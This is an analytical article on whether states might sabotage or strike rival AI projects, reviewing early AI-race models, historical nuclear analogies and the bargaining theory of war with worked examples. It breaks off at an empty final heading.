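# Preventive Attack and Sabotage in Models of the AI Race

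## What it means to attack a rival's AI project

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Most writing on the race concerns how fast the competitors go and how much care they take. A smaller body of work considers how one state might disable another's AI project, by covert sabotage or military force, before the project succeeds.

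Analysts now discuss that move in public. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Press coverage focused on the report's passages on bombing. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was one of the milder headlines. Collins (2026) left out "consider" in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) put "extremely reckless" at the top of its story.

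### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. To build one, its engineers set up a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run enormous amounts of text and other data through it. After each batch of data, the computers adjust the weights so that the program does slightly better. This process, called a training run, can last for months. It requires a building full of chips, a great deal of electricity and people who know how to keep it going. An attacker could target any of these.

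The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a lab needs them in bulk. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College put the clusters that train AI models at more than 100,000 GPUs. Few factories can make such chips. Most advanced ones come from plants in Taiwan, and those plants depend on lithography machines that a single Dutch company sells. Destroying a chip plant would therefore hold back a rival's growth for years. It would not affect the chips the rival has already installed, and it would hurt every other buyer too, quite possibly including the attacker.

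Data centers are the part that strategists discuss most. They are large, costly, and fixed in place, and they depend on local power and water. Vogt and Kollars point to planned "megacampuses" such as a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana that covers thirteen thousand acres. Nobody can hide a site that large. An attacker also doesn't have to destroy the computers inside, because losing some cooling units can be enough to take a whole center offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

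The location of data centers also matters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the largest US technology companies expected to spend some $670 billion on more of them in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's GDP. The United States therefore has both the lead and most of the targets. Vogt and Kollars think that being inside a nuclear power's borders gives American and Chinese data centers some protection from all but the most aggressive attackers.

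An attacker can target a data center's power supply instead of the data center itself. A single training run may soon draw a gigawatt, enough for a city. Backup generators keep an ordinary data center running through a blackout, but the largest new campuses need dedicated power stations. One proposed site in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt plant. Where a data center shares the public grid, an attack on its power also cuts electricity to nearby homes and hospitals, which harms more people and probably provokes an angrier response.

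The weights differ from everything else on the list because they are a file. Once training ends, the lab can copy them to a site in another country, and destroying the original building then destroys the model only if no copy survives. Labs also save partial copies during training, so an interrupted run can resume elsewhere if there are enough spare chips. Weights are more exposed to theft and tampering. A thief gets the finished model without paying to train it. A saboteur who secretly corrupts the weights or the training data may leave the owner with a model that fails or that the owner is afraid to use.

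An attack could also target the project's staff, because much of the knowledge of how to run a frontier project is unwritten and held by a small number of engineers. A hostile state might recruit one of them as an insider. It might also kill them, as assassins killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists from 2010 onward.

### Why a lead might seem worth attacking

States do not normally bomb each other's research laboratories over a technological lead. The argument that AI could be an exception rests on three ideas, each building on the one before.

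Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. An intelligence explosion could produce it quickly. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, which people still direct today, and each better system speeds up work on the next. Suppose that a country is six months ahead when this begins, and that its research then runs at ten times the old pace. By the time its rival reaches the same starting point, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The factor of ten is an assumption, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could keep the real figure well below it.

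A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Dominating a nuclear-armed rival would be hard, because nuclear weapons let a weak state do terrible damage to a strong one. The holder would need a way to find, disable or intercept nearly all of the rival's arsenal, or to win without a fight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Biden administration officials grew more concerned with AGI after ChatGPT's release in 2022, as a distinct set of ideas about AGI became popular in US policy circles.

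It is uncertain whether AI could give anyone such an advantage, and CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically turn into geopolitical dominance. But a government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a motive to attack, even if the expectation is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, trace the danger of an all-out race to states' expectation that the first to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

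### Kinds of attack, kinds of deterrence

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack comes from a state that believes its rival is about to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because an Iraqi bomb was at best years away. The textbook example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai desert. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes the two terms in its subtitle, but the US National Security Strategy of 2002 had already blurred them by extending "pre-emptive" to threats that were not yet imminent. Many writers on AI do the same.

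The distinction matters here because an attack on an unfinished AI model is nearly always preventive. The model cannot hurt anyone yet, so the attacker acts on a forecast of what the model will be able to do and how its owner will use it, and either part of the forecast may be wrong. An intelligence explosion would make the distinction somewhat less clear. If only weeks separated a training run from military dominance, a frightened government would call the threat imminent, with some justification.

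Attacks also differ in their means. Sabotage is damage by cyber operations, insiders or other covert methods. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted to it. Much of sabotage's appeal is that the attacker can deny it. The victim may mistake the damage for an accident, or suspect sabotage but be unable to prove it.

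A strike is an attack with military weapons on a data center, a chip plant or a power supply, and it is hard to deny. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and knocked out banking, payment and delivery services across the region. Kahn reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions reports that US or Israeli forces also hit a data center in Tehran that month.

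These cases show that a state at war will fire on data centers and can disable them. They are much weaker evidence about preventive attack, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. Vogt and Kollars interpret its aims as punishing American companies and threatening worse to come, and they do not include slowing American AI research among those aims. Bombing a rival's training site in peacetime would be a far bigger step.

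Deterrence, which means discouraging an act before it happens, also comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. For example, a state might warn that if anyone bombs its data centers, it will bomb theirs. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. After the Iranian attacks, for example, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that new data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. An attacker who expects its drones to be shot down has less reason to launch them, even if it expects no retaliation.

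A state that threatens to disable a rival's project if the rival tries for superintelligence is deterring racing mainly by denial, although the threat sounds like one of punishment. The attack would come before the project succeeded, and its purpose would be to make the attempt fail. Better defenses around the project also work by denial, but they deter the saboteur. A measure that makes attack less likely can therefore also make racing more attractive, and several of the later disagreements depend on this effect.

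### What the loser keeps

The Hoover Institution (2026), a research center at Stanford University, describes two simultaneous and barely controlled AI races, one between roughly five companies and one between the two superpowers. The prizes may look similar, but the consequences of losing differ between the two.

States have a stronger motive than companies to attack a rival's AI project, and more means to do it. A company that comes second in the race keeps its engineers, its chips and a smaller share of the market, and at worst its investors lose their money. It would gain if a rival's data center were destroyed, but its government punishes sabotage. A state that comes second may face a rival able to dictate terms to it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates one version of this argument, in which great powers fear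 for their security and survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence. No court can protect such a state, and it has an army and intelligence services that it can use before the race is over.

Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Let winning be worth 100 to either kind of racer, and let a world in which nobody wins be worth 0. A losing company keeps 20. A losing state suffers −200. Now take a racer that has fallen behind and has a 30 percent chance of winning:

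- Company: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44
- State: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−200) = −110

The company is glad to be in the race. The state would much rather that nobody finished it. Suppose that the state can attack, that an attack has a 60 percent chance of ending the race for good, and that it costs the attacker 50 in retaliation whether it works or not. Write *R* for what the state expects from racing on, *S* for what it gets if the race stops, *q* for the chance that the attack works and *c* for its cost. Attacking is better than racing on when

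*q* × (*S* − *R*) > *c*.

Here the left side is 0.6 × 110 = 66, which exceeds 50, so the state attacks. Its expected payoff from attacking is −94, which is better than the −110 it expects otherwise. The state attacks because it has fallen behind. If it had an even chance of winning, *R* would be −50, the left side would be 30, and it would not attack.

The leader must also account for a possible attack. With a 70 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff from an undisturbed race is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10. If its rival is going to attack with a 60 percent chance of success, that payoff falls to 4, not counting the leader's own deaths and destroyed buildings. Early models of the AI race left out this calculation because competitors in them could only trade safety for speed. The possibility of attack makes being ahead less valuable, which may persuade states to hold back or may only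 make the race more dangerous.

There are five competing answers. Some writers argue that racing defeats itself, because a state that pulls ahead gives rivals a reason to attack and stop it. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the same danger restrains states, because each expects rivals to disable any bid for dominance. Skeptics reply that preventive attack is unlikely and that threats of sabotage will not keep states restrained; Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of war low in absolute terms. Others, including Frelinger and Mueller and the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favor reassurance and resilience over threats, while CNAS wants governments to prepare to use force as a last resort. Much of the disagreement is about the values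 in the inequality. A government might not be able to tell in time whether a rival's project threatened it, and would then be guessing at *R*. The rival might rebuild within months of an attack, leaving *S* hardly better than *R*. The attack might also lead to a wider war, in which case *c* could outweigh any gain.

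## Early race models and early writing on preventive attack

The best-known early model of the AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which came from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford University. It examines how competition affects the chance that the first powerful AI causes a disaster. The competitors are called "teams" and can be companies or governments. Each team decides only how careful to be.

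### A race with one choice

Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Going from complete safety to no precautions therefore adds one point to a team's score. This helps a weak team little when *µ* is 10, but it can outweigh any difference in capability when *µ* is 0.5.

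The winner's safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works. If it does, the winner's payoff is 1 and each loser's is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone's payoff is 0. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish their AI. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

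Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, so that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the risk of disaster is now higher by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

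(*ε*/*µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as enmity between teams rises, because each team loses more by coming second. It also falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is then less likely to win and its own recklessness will probably never matter, while cutting a corner still gives it the same advantage.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong. If every team instead knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To match the leader, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning that way would also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader lowers its safety until these two payoffs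 are equal, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster.

Setting *µ* at 2 in the paper's formulas gives these overall risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
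| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

If two bitter rivals know neither their own capability nor each other's, the race is perfectly safe; if they know both, it ends in disaster more than 40% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues present the harmful effect of information as the paper's surprising result. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

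These percentages come from an invented game and are not forecasts. The abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), offers its lessons on the condition that the results "persist in more realistic models". In the unpublished *AI races*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached a milder conclusion from another simple model. Companies in that model are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because a disaster would hurt them too and they have better options, such as agreeing to publish safety research or holding a lottery to decide who drops out.

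Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot damage each other. A team's choice affects its rivals only by changing who finishes first and how dangerous the result is. Even a team with an enmity of 1 can respond to a rival only by hurrying. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements that would make the model more realistic, including imprecise information about capability, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time, but they don't list attacks between teams.

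Adding the option to attack would change the game most for the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up gains nothing if the leader wins, so an attack with a fair chance of putting it in front would tempt it even if it had to give up a lot to carry it out. Information would also become more dangerous. In the original model, the leader cuts corners because it knows that a rival is close. If teams could attack, the rival could also use information to choose its target.

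### States were there from the beginning

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between labs, but two of its three authors had already written about states. Researchers therefore did not start with labs and only later turn to states and their armies.

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how closely regulating AI resembles controlling nuclear weapons. Several writers had wanted governments to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper's abstract does not mention attack.

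In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong described a race between states to develop AI. They worried that a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, and use them to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. They thought the leader might then be able to safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival, and could keep its monopoly with far fewer deaths than it would have taken for the United States to remain the only nuclear power after 1949. They weren't much worried about drones or other military uses of AI, because a state that lags slightly in those can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

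The 2011 abstract mentions states, decisive strategic advantage and a disarming attack, but the state that uses force is the winner of the race, after its AI has succeeded. Shulman and Armstrong do not consider an attack by a state that has fallen behind and can still act.

Their abstract also announced a mathematical model, which includes no military action, not even the winner's attack. In the model, the risk of an accident depends on the number of competitors, the amount of luck in development times, the rate at which competitors can trade risk for speed, and how strongly each prefers to be the one that develops safe AI first. Most of these factors reappear in similar form in *Racing to the Precipice*, as the number of teams, the maximum capability and enmity.

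### Who wrote about attack

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote about a state that attacks because it is behind. In *Singularity Rising*, Miller (2012) imagined a US president giving orders to generals in a series of scenarios, and he later posted several of them in an online discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one, the Chinese project has twenty software engineers. The CIA has little hope of penetrating such a small project, so the president can only tell the generals to proceed quickly.

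In another scenario, American spies have found a bigger Chinese project that will finish a few months before the American one, and the president orders the generals to bomb it. The president plans to deter retaliation by telling China that the American team works in submarines its military cannot detect, and by promising China excellent treatment later if it does not strike back.

In the last and worst scenario, the spies know that China is about to activate its AI but not where. The president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs, expecting China to retaliate in kind and more than a billion people to die. The president reasons that the Chinese AI has a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, whereas the United States, with no competitor left, could spend a decade making its own AI safe. The person who replied to Miller's post agreed that things could get ugly.

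Miller's scenarios are fiction, and he did not turn them into a model. The book's main argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The president's speeches contain points that later writers had to work out again. In the last scenario, a warning is useless because China would respond by moving its team out of reach. The president telephones the Chinese premier to urge him to slow down, but the premier doesn't believe him. The premier has good reason not to, since the president admits to the generals that a lie would have been acceptable if it helped the American project win.

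Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more readers than *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from a year earlier on which he was second author and whose model did not include attacks. In the book, Bostrom wrote that a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign AI project by theft, bribery or conquest and, if that failed, might destroy the project instead, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. In a later chapter, he wrote that a project losing the race might launch a desperate strike on the leader, and that the leader, expecting this, might strike first. He added that even a narrow attack on a rival's project could set off a larger conflict, and that it might not work if the host country had taken precautions. Most of the later debate is already present in that passage.

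Bostrom also gave an example of how much time a lagging state might have. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches that turning point. On these numbers, the rival has at most a year after the leader's AI reaches human level to notice what is happening and decide whether to attack.

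As a historical comparison, Bostrom used the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some prominent intellectuals thought the United States should use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. One was Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher with a long record in anti-war movements, who later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Another was John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped create game theory and shaped American nuclear strategy.

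William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) distinguishes Russell's proposal, an ultimatum meant to bring about a world government, from von Neumann's, a surprise attack. An ultimatum gives the other side a chance to comply but also time to prepare, while a surprise attack gives it neither. Miller's president chooses a surprise attack in the last scenario.

The United States did neither. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and uranium mining, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for a violation. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two countries remained rivals for four decades without a nuclear war. That outcome counts against the view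 that a Soviet bomb made nuclear war certain. It is weaker evidence that waiting was safe, because the rivals came close to war more than once.

The nuclear case also differs from the AI race in who would attack. In the 1940s the country with the new technology could have used force, and its rival had no comparable weapon. In an AI race between the United States and China, the state that falls behind would still have its nuclear arsenal. Bostrom used the comparison mainly to ask whether a winner would use its advantage to rule everyone else. He called threatening a nuclear first strike today "borderline silly or morally obscene", but he thought better technology could make attack more tempting, because a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would have much less reason to hold back than Truman had.

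By 2018 a policy report had discussed preventive attack, though only for a paragraph. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues including Armstrong, came out of a meeting on AGI and the great powers that Shulman attended, held by the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit. They wrote that the closer one actor comes to AGI, the stronger the incentive for others to stop it, "potentially at all costs", and that mere suspicion could be enough. A country could not easily calm its rivals by promising that its AI was safe and would benefit everyone, because it would have trouble proving this technically and its rivals might have different values. They concluded that AGI could make war, including nuclear war, more likely.

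Duettmann and colleagues did not develop the idea. Their section on military strategy gives two examples of risk: competition over military uses of AI and the danger of drones in the hands of non-state groups. It does not mention attacks on AI projects, and its recommendations concern personal contact and cultural exchange between experts.

Yudkowsky (2023) made the idea of bombing data centers famous, but as a way to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs rather than to win a race. The ban, proposed in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, would have no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted states to track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk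 of war. Press reaction focused on that risk. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause.

The strike Yudkowsky proposed would enforce a rule that also binds the attacker. He expected AI to kill everyone no matter who built it, and he wrote that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool. If a state instead bombs a rival's data center while keeping its own running, the rival has no reason to see the attack as anything but an attempt to win. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because both could involve bombing the same buildings. But Yudkowsky's version at least offers the target something in return for stopping, since everyone else has stopped too.

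A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the race to a wide audience in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion could grow into an enormous one, with decisive military consequences. He mainly advised the United States to secure its lead and protect its labs from Chinese espionage. A Chinese official who accepted this argument would see the same lead as a reason to stop the American project. Critics soon used this point to argue against racing.

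### Why the models left attack out

Preventive attack had thus been discussed in print since at least 2012, but the main models of the race did not include it. None of these writers explained the omission, so any account of it is partly inference, though their texts contain some strong hints.

The most likely reason early models left out attack is that an AI project did not look like something anyone could bomb. Shulman and Armstrong contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large specialized equipment, with AI research, which needs only skilled people and computers. Bostrom thought a personal computer was enough for research and did not rule out a lone hacker making the final breakthrough. Duettmann and colleagues doubted in 2018 that anyone could reliably monitor all AGI projects, since nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. Similarly, in Miller's scenarios the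 president orders a limited strike only when the Chinese project is large enough for spies to find. Training runs then grew to need buildings visible from space, and by 2023 Yudkowsky could write about GPU clusters as targets. The texts document these beliefs about hardware, but it is a well-supported inference, not a documented fact, that the beliefs kept attack out of the models.

The purpose of the models probably mattered too, because the people who built them worried most about accidents. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that accidental risk deserved special attention because it threatened human extinction, whereas some people would probably survive even a nuclear war. *Racing to the Precipice* accordingly measures only the probability of an AI disaster. If a war killed millions and delayed AI, the deaths would not affect that probability, and the delay might lower it.

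Meanwhile, specialists in nuclear strategy had set superintelligence aside. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND had held with nuclear and AI experts the year before. They treated superintelligence as an extreme case with little relevance to nuclear warfare, because it would make the world unrecognizable and either save or destroy humanity. They focused on more modest systems, such as AI that helps a state find its enemy's missiles. To defeat such a system, participants in the last workshop suggested attacking its sensors and communications "rather than the AI itself". This makes sense for an AI that needs sensors to find missiles, but it does not carry over to a training run, which does not rely on them.

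Some writers may also have kept quiet deliberately, though the evidence for this is thin. Miller posted his scenarios in a discussion that began with *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI. Tomasik (2013) reported a friend's worry that talk of AI races would make governments start one sooner. He consulted people privately before posting and decided that the danger was small, partly because films had already made the basic idea familiar. The worry was about races in general, and it did not stop Tomasik or Miller from publishing.

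Tomasik's essay offers better evidence of how people were thinking. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the armed forces or other parts of the government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. The consensus among cadets and staff was that they would not, because this would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. They seem to have understood prevention as stopping American research. Tomasik did consider a country that attacks all others, but in that passage the attacker is the leader, acting before it loses its lead, and the technology is nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules).

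Finally, attack is hard to fit into a model as simple as *Racing to the Precipice*. Its teams choose once, at the same time, and the highest score wins. A model of attack needs a sequence of events, because a team has to see that it is losing before it can decide to strike. The target might then retaliate, hide its project or offer a deal, and each possibility adds another choice to solve for. Armstrong and colleagues said their version was "enough to gain useful insights", and it was enough for studying safety precautions. Studying attack also requires a theory of when states fight and when they settle, which political scientists already had in the bargaining theory of war.

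## The bargaining theory of war applied to AI races

The bargaining theory of war starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that could foresee how it would end could agree to that outcome beforehand and avoid the fighting. Yet wars keep happening, and Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement. An attack on an AI project raises the same question. A state that has fallen behind may dread losing the race, but the leading state does not want to lose its data centers and could offer something to keep them.

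### Why some deal should beat war

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with a quarrel over $100. Two states can agree on a split, or they can fight a war that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of whatever is at stake. Both prefer a peaceful deal to war whenever it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

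This result requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide what they are disputing. The second condition looks doubtful for AI if the first country to reach superintelligence takes everything. Fearon thought that few disputes were truly indivisible, because states can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) agreed that deals better than war exist even for indivisible disputes, but pointed out that the states may be unable to bind themselves to them. The lottery that Ord suggested for AI companies would have this weakness between states, because the loser would still have its chips and engineers and nobody could make it stand aside.

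### Secrets

One of Fearon's two main explanations for war is that states have private information and reasons to lie about it. If both states in the $100 quarrel are sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can give them $80 each. They could resolve their disagreement about who would win by comparing what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and a state that explains how it would win may spoil its own plan.

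Talk alone does not solve this. In one version of Fearon's model, only the state itself knows how much a war would cost it, and it can make an announcement before its rival makes a demand. The state wants its rival to think it is ready to fight whether or not it is, so the announcement changes neither the rival's demand nor the risk of war.

Governments in an AI race would have many secrets that they could not safely reveal or would have reason to misrepresent. A government that has planted malicious code in a rival's data center cannot prove it without helping the rival find the code. A lab's best model may be unreleased, and the lab's government has reason to understate the model's capabilities if it fears attack and to overstate them if it wants concessions.

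Better intelligence would remove some of this danger, but Powell doubts that secrets explain every war. Before the Second World War, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As Britain became more certain, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. If secrets had been the only problem, learning the truth should have led to a deal.

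### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state that will grow stronger cannot commit to not exploiting that strength. Suppose two states agree about everything, including that one will be much stronger next year. The rising state could promise to be generous, but next year it will be able to demand better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect its rival to attack later.

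Preventive war can happen even when neither side is aggressive or mistaken. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep its word. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war in a crisis that also had other causes.

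The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the period before a state builds superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. That emphasis seems right, because spies can sometimes uncover secrets, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could rewrite any agreement it had made before gaining that advantage.

### A two-period example

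A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when the problem leads to an attack. The prize that two states share today is worth 1, and everything after today is worth *d*. The leader would win a war today with probability *p*, and a war after its AI project has succeeded with the higher probability *q*. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

If the laggard attacks today, it expects (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*), minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the most that the leader can give it today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later the leader will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is *d*(1 − *q*) minus the cost of war to the laggard. As long as war costs the same at either time and the laggard would really fight later, the cost cancels out. The laggard then attacks if

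(1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) > 1 + *d*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *d*(*q* − *p*) > *p*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 3, three-quarters of the total value lies in the future. The laggard then has a reason to attack only if the leader's chance of winning will rise by more than one-sixth, from 0.5 to above about 0.67. A rise to 0.6 is too small, but a rise to 0.95 is more than enough.

The cost stops canceling out when it is so high that the laggard would no longer fight later. The leader can then take the entire future, and waiting is worth exactly 1. The table gives the laggard's payoffs at several costs:

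| Cost of war to the laggard | Attack today | Wait, if *q* = 0.6 | Wait, if *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the leader's chances will rise only to 0.6, the laggard waits, whatever war would cost it. If they will rise to 0.95, the laggard attacks unless war would cost it more than 1, a quarter of everything at stake.

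Both states could have avoided the war with a deal. If the leader gave up all of today's prize and a third of the future, each side would end up with 2, the same as it would expect from a war without costs. But when the future arrives, the laggard's threat to fight will be worth at most 0.15, so the leader will have no reason to hand over the promised 1.

The value of *d* depends on how soon the shift in power comes, because "today" covers everything before the shift. If at least half of the total value lies before the shift, *d* is no more than 1, and no shift from an even start is large enough to justify an attack. If *d* is 10, a shift of just over 0.05 is enough. An intelligence explosion would therefore make attack more tempting by raising *q* and by bringing the shift closer, which raises *d*.

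*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would act on this motive, and they fit the example well. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they will never expect a high *q*. Cyberattacks and strikes might not eliminate a rival's program, so the laggard's chance of success today may be poor. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which could push the cost of war far above 1. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and it describes a similar gamble as especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

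The example also makes war more decisive than an attack on an AI project would usually be. In the example, the winner takes everything forever, while a state that bombs a data center might only postpone the shift. If the rival can recover within a year, the attack is worth much less to the laggard than the table suggests.

### The size of the shift and the cost of war

Fearon's full model has endless rounds. With *k* for the laggard's cost of war, and δ for how much a state values the next round compared with this one, the laggard attacks if

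δ*q* − *p* > *k*(1 − δ)².

When δ is 0.75, *d* is 3 and the cost of war has about a sixteenth of its full weight. When δ is 0.99, it has one ten-thousandth. The cost matters little to patient states in this model because they bear it once but keep the gains from winning forever.

Powell instead assumes that war destroys a share of everything the states could have divided, in every later round as well. Call that share *L*, and let Δ be the rise in the leader's chance of winning. If the states are patient enough, the laggard attacks when

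Δ(1 − *L*) > *L*.

A war that destroys a tenth of the stakes is worth fighting to prevent a shift of 0.12. If war destroys a third of them, the shift must exceed 0.5, which is impossible if the two sides start out even. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than a third of what they could have shared, so on Powell's assumption even a very large shift would not justify one. Sabotage might destroy very little, which makes it more tempting as long as the attacker is confident that the conflict will stay small.

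Powell's condition compares the bargaining surplus, which is the value the states preserve by not fighting, with the shift in power from one round to the next. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has many rounds in which it is still weak enough to want to offer its rival concessions. A sudden shift leaves only one such round, and the rising state may not be able to concede enough in it to prevent an attack.

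The same mechanism can explain pre-emptive attack. If striking first improves a state's odds, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Two countries that could each cripple the other's data centers in a surprise attack would have this problem even if neither country's AI was improving.

### Whether the rival can see it coming

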